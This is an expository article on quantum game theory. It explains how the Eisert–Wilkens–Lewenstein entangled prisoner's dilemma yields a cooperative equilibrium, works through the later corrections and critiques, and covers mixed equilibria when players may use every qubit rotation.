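# Quantum game theory and the prisoner's dilemma: what it shows about cooperation

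## The prisoner's dilemma and the quantum ideas needed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. In its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by acting selfishly but end up worse off when both do so. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation in California usually get the credit for discovering it in 1950. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing against the other.

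Quantum game theory studies how games change when the players have quantum technology, such as pairs of specially prepared particles. One of its earliest results comes from *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1999), which presents a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the players make their moves by acting on two linked particles. The paper found that two self-interested players would then cooperate. Understanding this result requires a little game theory and a little quantum mechanics.

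### The payoffs

Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. In the prisoners' story, cooperating means keeping silent and defecting means confessing. These are the payoffs that Eisert and colleagues used, with Alice's first in each cell:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

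Each payoff has a customary letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 a player earns by defecting against a cooperator. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3, and P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating against a defector, is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game in its simplest form by the ordering T > R > P > S.

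If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Alice does better by defecting in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess Bob's move or know his payoffs. Cooperation is *strictly dominated* for her, meaning that some other move gives a higher payoff against every choice the opponent could make. The table is symmetric, so cooperation is strictly dominated for Bob too. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

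A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can defect and get 5 instead of 3. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are not equilibria either, because the cooperating player can defect and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium.

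An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation pays both players more. The other three outcomes are, including the lopsided ones, since any move away from (5, 0) lowers Alice's payoff. Mutual cooperation is the only Pareto optimal outcome that pays both players the same. Eisert and colleagues write that it is the only Pareto optimal outcome in the ordinary game, which is too strong by their own definition.

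A player may also leave the choice to chance. A *mixed strategy* picks among moves at random with chosen probabilities. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob, independently, with probability q. Weighting each cell by its probability gives Alice an expected payoff of

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q).

Alice controls only p, which appears in her expected payoff with a minus sign. Whatever Bob's q, a higher probability of cooperating lowers her expected payoff, so her best choice is p = 0. The same holds for Bob, so mutual defection remains the equilibrium even when the players can randomize. If both toss fair coins, each expects 2.25, well above the 1 of mutual defection, but either of them could then expect 3 by defecting outright.

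Many writers add another condition, 2R > T + S, which these payoffs meet because 6 is more than 5. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives it as a requirement for repeated play, where it stops the players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns here averages 2.5 a round, against 3 for steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5. The condition also matters in a single round. With T at 7, two players who each cooperate with probability 5/6 expect about 3.08 apiece, so full cooperation is no longer Pareto optimal once mixed strategies count. With the payoffs in the table, the two payoffs in a cell add up to at most 6, so no lottery over the cells can give both players more than 3, however they coordinate it and whatever device they use.

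### Why the players are stuck

The table creates a dilemma only if the players meet just once. In repeated play, each can respond to the other's past moves, and *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) showed, with a mathematical model and a computer tournament, how cooperation based on reciprocity can get started and survive.

The players also cannot bind themselves to cooperate. Letting them talk would not solve the dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, although popular accounts often blame the prisoners' separate cells. Suppose Alice and Bob both promise to cooperate. If Alice believes Bob, she does best by breaking her promise and getting 5 instead of 3. If she doubts him, she does best by breaking it and getting 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk". Letting Bob watch Alice move first does not help either. If she cooperated,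 he would defect to get 5 instead of 3, so she foresees this and defects. An enforceable agreement would change the outcome by changing the game itself.

The last requirement is that the payoffs reflect everything a player cares about in an outcome, which may include the other player's welfare, a guilty conscience or the state of the world. If the prisoners would rather serve extra years than betray a friend, the correct table for them has different numbers and is probably not a prisoner's dilemma. The players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saintly charity workers, each of whom wants only to feed the children of the city she has chosen. A donor's rules put them in a prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia also describes a proposed solution that quietly alters the payoffs as "a disguised way of changing the subject". A solution that alters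 the available moves deserves the same suspicion.

### One qubit

In *Quantum Games*, Eisert and Wilkens describe a simple way for a referee to use coins to learn the players' choices and pay them. The referee hands each player a coin with heads up. A player leaves the coin alone to cooperate or turns it over to defect. The players return the coins, and the referee looks at them and pays out according to the table. The quantum version keeps this procedure but replaces the coins.

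The replacement is the *qubit*, the smallest quantum carrier of information. An electron can serve as one, with its spin pointing up or down. Like a coin, a qubit has two basic states, which physicists would usually write |0⟩ and |1⟩ and which here are |C⟩ and |D⟩. Unlike a coin, it can also be in a *superposition* of them,

α|C⟩ + β|D⟩,

where α and β are complex numbers, called amplitudes, that satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. Nobody can read the amplitudes off directly. A *measurement* gives C with probability |α|² and D with probability |β|², and afterwards the qubit is in whichever state the measurement gave. The state (|C⟩ + |D⟩)/√2, for instance, gives each result half of the time.

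A qubit's amplitudes, unlike the probabilities for a tossed coin, can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. The states (|C⟩ + |D⟩)/√2 and (|C⟩ − |D⟩)/√2 both give C half of the time if measured straight away. The Hadamard operation turns |C⟩ into (|C⟩ + |D⟩)/√2 and |D⟩ into (|C⟩ − |D⟩)/√2. Applying it to the first state makes the two contributions to |D⟩ cancel, so the qubit ends up as |C⟩ with certainty. Applying it to the second makes the contributions to |C⟩ cancel, leaving |D⟩ with certainty. As the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) points out, a change of sign that an immediate measurement cannot detect can therefore change the result of a later one.

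The Hadamard operation is an example of a *unitary operation*. Such an operation acts on the amplitudes through a matrix U whose inverse is U†, the matrix obtained by swapping rows with columns and taking complex conjugates. Unitary operations are exactly the linear ones that keep |α|² + |β|² equal to 1 for every state, and each of them can be undone. For a single qubit one can picture them as rotations. The moves in a quantum game are rotations that a player applies to his or her own qubit. Cooperating means doing nothing. Defecting means a flip, which sends |C⟩ to −|D⟩ and |D⟩ to |C⟩. Between the two lies a family of partial turns, with an angle θ from 0 to π, that take

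|C⟩ to cos(θ/2)|C⟩ − sin(θ/2)|D⟩.

A measurement then gives C with probability cos²(θ/2), which is 1 at θ = 0, 3/4 at θ = π/3 and 1/2 at θ = π/2. A lone qubit is therefore no more useful to a player than a weighted coin, a point Landsburg (2011) makes in *Quantum Game Theory* about what he calls a quantum penny. Other rotations of the qubit do no better, because only the probability of reading C affects the result. If Alice and Bob each hold a separate qubit, their results are independent, so the formula for mixed strategies applies and defection still dominates.

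### Two entangled qubits

Two qubits together have four basic states, |CC⟩, |CD⟩, |DC⟩ and |DD⟩, where the first letter refers to Alice's qubit and the second to Bob's. A superposition can spread over all four. The important example here is

(|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2,

where i is the square root of −1. Since |i|² = 1, a measurement of both qubits gives CC half of the time and DD half of the time, and the two results never disagree.

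This state is *entangled*, meaning that it can't be described by giving each qubit its own state. If Alice's qubit were in some state a|C⟩ + b|D⟩ and Bob's in c|C⟩ + d|D⟩, the pair would have amplitudes ac for CC, ad for CD, bc for DC and bd for DD. The amplitude for CD has to be zero, so either a or d is zero. But CC can't occur if a is zero, and DD can't occur if d is zero. Both do occur, so no such pair of separate states exists.

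Matching results alone are not mysterious, since identical cards in two sealed envelopes would also match. Entangled qubits differ from such cards when the players rotate them before measuring. For the closely related pair (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2, if Alice turns her qubit through θ_A and Bob turns his through θ_B, Landsburg calculates that their results differ with probability sin²((θ_A − θ_B)/2). Suppose Alice picks either 0° or 90° and Bob picks either 45° or 135°. Their results differ about 14.6% of the time when their angles are 45° apart, and about 85% of the time at 0° and 135°. If the particles had carried prepared answers for every angle, like the cards, then whenever the answers for 0° and 135° differed, at least one pair of neighbors in the chain 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° would also have to differ. With three neighboring pairs, that could happen at most about 44% of the time. The entangled particles'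 results differ about 85% of the time, so answers prepared in advance cannot explain them.

### Why entanglement carries no messages

It is tempting to conclude that Alice's action reaches across to Bob's qubit, and that the players could use the pair to signal their intentions. They cannot. Start from (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2 and let Alice turn her qubit through an angle θ. The pair is now in the state

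[cos(θ/2)|CC⟩ − sin(θ/2)|DC⟩ + i sin(θ/2)|CD⟩ + i cos(θ/2)|DD⟩]/√2.

Bob reads C in the first two terms, with a total probability of (cos²(θ/2) + sin²(θ/2))/2. This is one half for every θ, as it was before Alice acted. Measuring her qubit does not change Bob's odds either. If she reads C, Bob will also read C, but she cannot choose her result, and Bob, who does not know it, still has an even chance of either result. In general, nothing Alice does to her own qubit changes the odds of any measurement Bob makes on his alone. Physicists call this *no-signalling*, and if it failed, people could send messages faster than light.

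So in the prisoner's dilemma, neither player can learn from an entangled pair what the other has done, and they cannot use it to send each other a promise. Alice's rotation changes only the relation between the two qubits, which can be detected once someone brings together both qubits or the measurement results from both. In the 1999 game, the players send their qubits back to a single device, which undoes the entangling operation and measures the pair to determine the payoffs.

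Eisert and colleagues claim that players in that game "escape the dilemma" if both use quantum strategies, because one pair of quantum moves is a Nash equilibrium and gives each player a payoff of 3. Whether they do depends on which moves the rules allow, who supplies the entangled pair, and whether the quantum game is still the same game as the one in the table.

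## How the Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein game produces cooperation

The EWL game, named after Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, who published it in 1999, keeps the payoff table of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but changes how the players' choices determine their payoffs. Alice and Bob each rotate one qubit of an entangled pair instead of reporting C or D. A referee then converts the pair into a record of C or D for each player and pays them according to the records. Both players can earn 3 in equilibrium because the entanglement lets each player's rotation affect both records.

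### A round of the game

1. The referee prepares two qubits in the state |CC⟩.
2. The referee applies an operation J to both qubits together, which entangles them, and hands one qubit to each player.
3. Alice rotates her qubit and Bob rotates his, neither knowing what the other has done.
4. The players return the qubits, and the referee applies J†, the inverse of J.
5. The referee measures both qubits, reads CC, CD, DC or DD, and pays the players from the table.

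The operation J uses the flip D, which sends |C⟩ to −|D⟩ and |D⟩ to |C⟩. Writing D⊗D for a flip of both qubits,

J = exp(iγ D⊗D/2) = cos(γ/2) + i sin(γ/2) D⊗D.

The second form follows because flipping both qubits twice restores every state: each qubit picks up a minus sign, and the two signs cancel. J therefore superposes "leave the pair alone" and "flip both", and the number γ sets the proportion. Applied to the starting state, it gives

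J|CC⟩ = cos(γ/2)|CC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DD⟩.

At γ = 0 the qubits are not entangled. At the maximum, γ = π/2, each player receives one qubit of the state (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2. Alice applies a rotation U_A to her qubit and Bob applies U_B to his. The referee then applies J† and measures the resulting state, J†(U_A⊗U_B)J|CC⟩. When both players leave their qubits alone, J† undoes J, the referee reads CC, and each player gets a payoff of 3.

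In their lecture notes, Eisert and Wilkens make J† part of the measurement. The referee checks which of four entangled states the returned pair is in, the ones J makes from |CC⟩, |CD⟩, |DC⟩ and |DD⟩. The probabilities are the same, but this version makes it easier to see that, at maximal entanglement, the players' moves are recorded only in the joint state of the two qubits.

### The permitted moves

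Eisert and colleagues allowed the players a family of rotations with two angles, θ from 0 to π and φ from 0 to π/2. A rotation U(θ, φ) acts on the two basic states like this:

|C⟩ becomes e^(iφ) cos(θ/2)|C⟩ − sin(θ/2)|D⟩,

|D⟩ becomes sin(θ/2)|C⟩ + e^(−iφ) cos(θ/2)|D⟩.

The matrix U(θ, φ) has rows (e^(iφ) cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)) and (−sin(θ/2), e^(−iφ) cos(θ/2)). The angle θ sets how far the qubit turns from C towards D, much as a coin's weighting sets the odds of each side. The angle φ changes the phases of the amplitudes, a change that measuring the qubit immediately would not detect.

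Three members of the family matter most. Cooperation is C = U(0, 0), which does nothing, and defection is D = U(π, 0), the flip. The third, Q = U(0, π/2), has no classical counterpart. It multiplies |C⟩ by i and |D⟩ by −i. Every permitted rotation is a superposition of the three:

U(θ, φ) = cos(θ/2) cos φ · C + cos(θ/2) sin φ · Q + sin(θ/2) · D.

The squares of the three weights add up to 1. Most of what follows comes from this formula.

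The family leaves out many rotations that a player with a real qubit could perform. Benjamin and Hayden (2001) objected to this restriction in *Comment on “Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies”*, and the equilibrium described below depends on it.

### Keeping the old game inside the new one

Good outcomes in a quantum game are relevant to the prisoner's dilemma only if the game contains the prisoner's dilemma. Eisert and colleagues therefore required J to commute with D⊗D, D⊗C and C⊗D, which means that applying J before or after any of these moves gives the same state. The J above meets this requirement because it combines only the identity and D⊗D, and D commutes with itself. Rotations with φ = 0 also commute with J because they combine only C and D.

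When both players keep φ at 0, J† commutes with their moves and cancels J, so the entanglement has no effect on the outcome. For any γ, the game then reduces to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with mixed strategies, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The quantum game reproduces every payoff of the classical one, so Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein say the two can be compared fairly. They are still different games. Adding a third move to the classical table would also preserve its four original cells, and a new equilibrium in the larger table would be unsurprising. We still have to explain how Q affects the records.

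### The table for C, D and Q

At maximal entanglement, working through the protocol for general angles gives four probabilities, with Alice's record first:

P(CC) = [cos(φ_A + φ_B) cos(θ_A/2) cos(θ_B/2)]²

P(DC) = [sin φ_A cos(θ_A/2) sin(θ_B/2) − cos φ_B cos(θ_B/2) sin(θ_A/2)]²

P(CD) = [sin φ_B cos(θ_B/2) sin(θ_A/2) − cos φ_A cos(θ_A/2) sin(θ_B/2)]²

P(DD) = [sin(φ_A + φ_B) cos(θ_A/2) cos(θ_B/2) + sin(θ_A/2) sin(θ_B/2)]²

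Alice's expected payoff is 3P(CC) + 5P(DC) + P(DD), and Bob's is 3P(CC) + 5P(CD) + P(DD).

Suppose Alice plays Q and Bob plays C. Then φ_A = π/2 and the other three angles are zero. P(CC) is cos²(π/2) = 0, both mixed records have probability 0, and P(DD) is sin²(π/2) = 1. Each player gets 1. If Bob plays D instead, θ_B = π, so cos(θ_B/2) = 0 and only the first term of P(DC) survives. It equals 1, so Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0. If both play Q, the phases add up to π, cos²π = 1, and the referee reads CC with certainty. The other entries follow in the same way:

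| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D | Bob plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice plays Q** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Defection (D) no longer dominates. It is the best reply to C, but Q is the best reply to both D and Q. C is not the best reply to any of the three moves, so neither player has a reason to play the original cooperative move. In equilibrium both players play Q and get the reward for mutual cooperation.

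### Q flips both records

Every entry in the table follows from one rule. Both records start as C, a player who chooses D flips their own record, and a player who chooses Q flips both.

If Alice plays Q against C, both records change from C to D, and each player gets 1. If she plays Q against D, Bob's defection turns CC into CD and her Q turns CD into DC, so the referee scores Alice as the defector and Bob as the cooperator. If both play Q, each record flips twice and returns to C.

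When Alice alone plays Q, she produces the same state as if both players had defected. The players start with the entangled state (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2. Alice's move multiplies the first term by i and the second by −i, which gives (i|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2. If both players defect instead, they flip both qubits of the original state, turning |CC⟩ into |DD⟩ and |DD⟩ into |CC⟩, which also gives (i|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2. The referee therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

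The same thing happens whatever Bob does. Q and D anticommute, meaning that QD = −DQ. Moving Alice's Q past J therefore reverses the sign in J's exponent and turns J into J†. At maximal entanglement this gives

J†(Q⊗1)J = J†J†(Q⊗1) = −i (D⊗D)(Q⊗1),

where Q⊗1 means that Q acts on Alice's qubit and nothing happens to Bob's. On any pair of definite records, Q⊗1 only multiplies the state by i or −i, which does not affect the measurement. D⊗D flips both records.

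Du, Xu and colleagues (2002), in *Playing Prisoner's Dilemma with Quantum Rules*, explain the result by saying that one player's action on one qubit affects the state of the other, so that entanglement acts as a "contract" between the players. The claim that one qubit affects the other is misleading, because no-signalling applies to Q as it does to any other rotation. Bob's measurement result changes because J† combines the two qubits before the measurement. The contract comparison is also loose, since neither player agrees to anything. The rules fix the entanglement γ, and each player then chooses the strategy that gives them the best payoff.

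Still, the effect on incentives resembles that of a penalty clause. In the ordinary game, Alice's move cannot change what the referee reads about Bob, but here it can. If Alice plays Q, Bob earns 1 from C, 0 from D and 3 from Q. Even if the temptation payoff T were 1,000, Bob would gain nothing by defecting against Q, because the referee would give the 1,000 to Alice.

The same method works for other two-move games. In Eisert and Wilkens's version of Chicken, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 2. The ordinary game has two equilibria in which only one player defects, and a mixed equilibrium that gives each player 4 on average. With the two-parameter rotations and maximal entanglement, the only equilibrium is (Q, Q), which gives each player 6.

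### Why (Q, Q) is an equilibrium

The table shows that Q is the best of the three named moves against Q. But Alice can choose any angles in the two-parameter set, so (Q, Q) is an equilibrium there only if no other choice gives her a higher payoff against Q.

Let Bob play Q and Alice play a rotation U(θ, φ), written as the superposition of C, Q and D given earlier. The C part leads to the records DD, the Q part to CC and the D part to CD. These are three different results, so their amplitudes have no chance to reinforce or cancel each other, and the squares of the weights are simply the probabilities. Alice's expected payoff is therefore

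1·cos²(θ/2) cos²φ + 3·cos²(θ/2) sin²φ + 0·sin²(θ/2),

a weighted average of 1, 3 and 0. It cannot exceed 3, and it equals 3 only at θ = 0 and φ = π/2, which is Q itself. Every other permitted rotation costs Alice something. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Bob, and (Q, Q) is a Nash equilibrium.

(Q, Q) is also Pareto optimal, because the payoffs still come from the four original cells, and no lottery over those can give both players more than 3. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, since either player could switch to Q and get 5. Eisert and colleagues state that (Q, Q) is the only equilibrium in the two-parameter set, but do not print the proof.

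Bordg, Lachnitt and He (2020), in *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, formalized the game in Isabelle, a computer proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if each step follows from its logical rules. Their library, *Isabelle Marries Dirac* (2020), contains proofs that mutual defection is an equilibrium at γ = 0 but not at γ = π/2, and that (Q, Q) at γ = π/2 is both an equilibrium and Pareto optimal. These theorems all concern the two-parameter set of moves, and they confirm the algebra without establishing whether that set is a reasonable one.

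### How much entanglement it takes

With less than maximal entanglement, Q works only some of the time. The calculation with J† and Q now gives

J†(Q⊗1)J = (cos γ − i sin γ D⊗D)(Q⊗1).

So if Alice plays Q and Bob plays C or D, both records flip with probability sin²γ and neither flips with probability cos²γ. When both players play Q, the two effects cancel exactly instead of each occurring at random. The pair (Q, Q) therefore pays 3 each at every γ, even at γ = 0, where Q has no effect that a referee could detect. The remaining question is whether a player would gain by switching away from Q.

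Against an opponent who plays D, Q produces the record DC with probability sin²γ and CD otherwise, so it earns 5 sin²γ on average. D earns 1 and C earns 0. As before, any other permitted rotation earns a weighted average of these three payoffs. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium when 5 sin²γ ≤ 1, which holds for γ up to arcsin √(1/5), or about 0.464.

Against an opponent who plays Q, a defector avoids the flip with probability cos²γ and so earns 5 cos²γ on average. Against the same opponent, playing Q earns 3 and playing C earns 3 − 2 sin²γ, which is never more than 3. (Q, Q) is therefore an equilibrium once 5 cos²γ falls to 3, at γ = arcsin √(2/5), or about 0.685. Between the two thresholds, Q is the best reply to D, and D is the best reply to Q.

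| γ | Equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.464 | (D, D) | 1 each |
| 0.464 to 0.685 | (D, Q) and (Q, D) | 5 cos²γ for the player of D, 5 sin²γ for the player of Q |
| 0.685 to π/2 | (Q, Q) | 3 each |

Du and colleagues give the same two thresholds and the same payoffs in the middle band. They measure entanglement by its entropy, which is zero for separate qubits and greatest at γ = π/2. The thresholds are at about 30% and 51% of the maximum entropy, so the cooperative equilibrium needs roughly half of the possible entanglement.

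At the first threshold, the players' combined payoff jumps from 2 to 5. The player using D gets the entire gain and receives 4, while the player using Q still receives 1. As γ grows toward the second threshold, the split moves gradually from 4 and 1 to 3 and 2. At the second threshold, the combined payoff jumps from 5 to 6, and the gain goes to the player who was already using Q.

In the middle band, the players face a different dilemma. Each would like to be the one who defects, but if both defect they get 1 each, the worst combined result. Elgazzar (2024), in *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the situation to Chicken. The rules are symmetric, so they don't determine whether Alice or Bob should defect. The players could randomize, and the payoffs above give a symmetric equilibrium in which each plays Q with probability 5 sin²γ − 1 and D otherwise. When sin²γ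 is 0.3, each plays Q half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.25.

The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. Elgazzar derives them for any prisoner's dilemma. In the notation of the payoff table, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium when sin²γ exceeds (P − S)/(T − S), and (Q, Q) becomes one when sin²γ reaches (T − R)/(T − S). A larger temptation T raises the second threshold, which would be 0.97 with T at 100 and the other payoffs unchanged. (Q, Q) is an equilibrium for every value of T only when the entanglement is maximal.

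For some payoffs the thresholds come in the opposite order. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, (Q, Q) is an equilibrium when sin²γ is at least 0.2, and (D, D) remains one until sin²γ reaches 0.4. Between these values, each player does best by matching the other's choice of Q or D. Entanglement then makes cooperation possible but not the only reasonable choice, so the players need some reason to trust each other to pick the better equilibrium.

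### The "miracle move" and its correction

Eisert and colleagues also considered an unfair game at maximal entanglement, in which Alice may use any rotation in the two-parameter set but Bob may use only classical moves, the rotations U(θ, 0). They advised Alice to play M = U(π/2, π/2), which they called the "miracle move". It would earn her at least 3 against every classical move and leave Bob with at most 1/2. They concluded that in repeated play, always playing M would outperform tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

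The promise fails for the game as they defined it. Put φ_A = θ_A = π/2 and φ_B = 0 into the four probabilities. P(CC) and P(CD) vanish, P(DC) is (1 − sin θ)/2 and P(DD) is (1 + sin θ)/2, where θ is Bob's angle. Alice's payoff is

5(1 − sin θ)/2 + (1 + sin θ)/2 = 3 − 2 sin θ,

and Bob's is (1 + sin θ)/2. If Bob plays C or D, sin θ is zero and Alice does get 3. If he plays the quarter turn E = U(π/2, 0), her payoff falls to 1, and so does his.

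Bordg and He (2019), in another *Comment on “Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies”*, published this correction. They came across the error while formalizing the game in Isabelle, some twenty years after the original paper. Against M, they point out, E is Bob's best classical reply, so the players are back at the payoffs of mutual defection. Always playing M would be a poor plan for repeated play too, since an opponent who noticed it could answer with E in every round. These are the payoffs they calculate at maximal entanglement:

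| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D | Bob plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1.5, 4 |
| **Alice plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0.5 |
| **Alice plays Q** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 0.5 |
| **Alice plays M** | 3, 0.5 | 3, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary game, playing E is the same as tossing a fair coin to choose between C and D, but against M it is not. M is an equal superposition of Q and D, and E is an equal superposition of C and D. Two combinations, Q with D and D with C, would give DC, which pays Alice 5, but their amplitudes have opposite signs and cancel. The other two, Q with C and D with D, both give DD, and their amplitudes reinforce, so the referee reads DD every time. If Bob instead tossed a real coin to choose between C and D, the amplitudes would not cancel, and Alice would get 3 on average.

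Bordg and He conclude that M "is of no advantage". That is fair for M itself, but their table shows that Alice can still exploit a classical opponent by tossing her own coin to play Q or D with equal probability. D earns her 5, 1 and 3 in the three columns, and Q earns 1, 5 and 3, so she averages 3 in each. She also averages 3 at every angle θ, because D earns 5 cos²(θ/2) + sin²(θ/2) and Q earns cos²(θ/2) + 5 sin²(θ/2), which always add up to 6. Bob averages 1/2. The coin toss therefore gives Alice the advantage that Eisert and colleagues had promised for M.

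According to Bordg and colleagues, Eisert and colleagues acknowledged the error in private communication, found a way to restore their conclusion, and published an erratum in *Physical Review Letters* in 2020. The revised text that Eisert and colleagues posted in March of that year reverses the sign in J, which becomes exp(−iγ D⊗D/2). This has the same effect on the payoffs as reversing the sign of every φ. The contributions to DC from M and E now reinforce each other, and those to DD cancel. Alice's payoff becomes 3 + 2 sin θ, which is never below 3, and Bob's becomes (1 − sin θ)/2. Flitney and Abbott had printed these formulas in a 2002 review of the field, and Bordg and He had listed them as mistakes, which they were for the original J.

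The revision also has a sign error: the off-diagonal entries in its printed matrix for M have the opposite signs to those given by the definition, U(π/2, π/2). With the printed matrix, Alice's payoff would again be 3 − 2 sin θ. The table for C, D and Q, the proof for (Q, Q) and the thresholds are the same for either sign of J.

The miracle move is more sensitive, because the two-parameter set includes positive values of φ but not negative ones. Under the original J, the rotation U(π/2, −π/2) guarantees Alice 3, but it is not a permitted move.

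## What happens when players may use every quantum move

In their 2001 comment, Benjamin and Hayden let Alice and Bob use every rotation of their qubits, the set physicists call SU(2), instead of only the two-parameter set. At maximal entanglement, (Q, Q) is then no longer an equilibrium, and neither is any other pair of definite moves. Equilibria still exist if the players randomize, but they give each player 2.25 or 2.5 instead of 3.

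### The missing move

The two-parameter set is not *closed under composition*, meaning that one permitted move followed by another can equal a forbidden move. D followed by Q is an example. D sends |C⟩ to −|D⟩, which Q turns into i|D⟩. D sends |D⟩ to |C⟩, which Q turns into i|C⟩. The combined move swaps the two basic states and multiplies both by i. Physicists write it iσx, or X for short. No permitted values of θ and φ produce it.

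Benjamin and Hayden doubt that any reasonable physical limit, such as poor equipment, could produce a set like this, because anyone who can perform D and Q can perform X by doing both.

X is also the best reply to Q. At maximal entanglement, D flips a player's own record and Q flips both records. X combines D and Q, so it flips the player's own record twice, which restores it, and changes only the opponent's. If Bob plays Q, both records change from C to D. If Alice plays X against him, his record changes back to C, and the referee pays her 5 and him nothing.

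Together with X, the three named moves generate everything. Any rotation of a qubit is a superposition

U = w·C + x·X + y·D + z·Q,

where the weights are real numbers whose squares add up to 1. The two-parameter set contains only the rotations with x = 0 and no negative weights.

### Four moves in a cycle

There are four ways to flip two records, and each belongs to one move: C flips neither, D the player's own, Q both, and X only the opponent's. Counting flips gives the whole table for maximal entanglement:

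| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D | Bob plays Q | Bob plays X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Alice plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Alice plays Q** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice plays X** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every row and every column contains each of the four outcomes once, so whatever Bob plays, Alice has a move that earns her 5. D beats C, Q beats D, X beats Q, and C beats X. Du and colleagues also describe this cycle, which resembles rock, paper, scissors with four moves.

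Both players still receive the reward payoff in four cells, including (Q, Q) and (D, X), but none of these cells is stable. The 1999 set of moves had a stable outcome because it left out X, the best reply to Q, so the cycle of best replies ended at Q.

### Why no definite move is safe

The table covers only four moves, but Benjamin and Hayden proved that none of the infinitely many others is safe either. Their proof relies on the fact that, when two qubits are maximally entangled, anything Alice does to hers has the same effect on the pair as something Bob could have done to his.

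Let Alice's rotation U have rows (a, b) and (−b*, a*), where the star marks a complex conjugate and |a|² + |b|² = 1. Acting on her half of (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2, it produces

[a|CC⟩ + ib|CD⟩ − b*|DC⟩ + ia*|DD⟩]/√2.

Now suppose Alice does nothing and Bob applies the rotation V with rows (a, ib*) and (ib, a*). Writing out his result gives the same four terms. (The comment prints the second entry of V without the complex conjugate, a slip that leaves the argument intact.)

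If Alice has played U, Bob can therefore treat the pair as though he had already applied V. He undoes V with V† and then defects. The combined move DV† leaves the pair as if Alice had cooperated and Bob had defected, so the referee reads CD, and Bob scores 5 and Alice scores 0.

Bob doesn't see Alice's move, but whatever it is, he has a better reply unless he already gets 5. In an equilibrium neither player has a better reply, so Bob must get 5. The game is symmetric, so Alice must get 5 too. But no outcome pays more than 6 in total, so no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium.

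Landsburg makes the same argument compactly with quaternions, which are numbers with four real parts. Each move corresponds to a unit quaternion. The product of the two players' quaternions is a third, and the squares of its four parts are the probabilities of the four records. Whatever Bob chooses, Alice can pick a quaternion that gives the product she wants. A pure equilibrium therefore exists only if one outcome is best for both players, and a prisoner's dilemma has no such outcome because T exceeds R. Benjamin and Hayden add that the property they use also holds for larger entangled systems, so their conclusion extends to symmetric games with more than two moves.

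### Equilibria for players who randomize

Equilibria return when players may use mixed strategies. *Quantum game theory for 2×2 games* (2026) proves that every simultaneous two-player, two-move quantum game has at least one mixed-strategy equilibrium, even when players may randomize over the whole continuum of rotations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one equilibrium has both players choosing among C, D, Q and X with equal probability. Against such an opponent, each of the four moves earns 5, 3, 1 or 0 equally often, an average of 2.25. No other rotation does better. Against any one of Bob's four moves, the four parts of Alice's rotation lead to four different records, so, as in the proof for (Q, Q), her payoff is an average of the entries in that move's column, weighted by w², x², y² and z². Averaged over Bob's four equally likely moves, her payoff is 2.25 whatever the weights.

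Benjamin and Hayden reached the same payoff by letting each player draw uniformly at random from all rotations. Two players who toss fair coins in the ordinary game get the same average payoff, but each could do better by defecting. In the quantum game, neither can gain by changing strategy, because a player cannot change the odds of the recorded outcomes while the other is playing at random.

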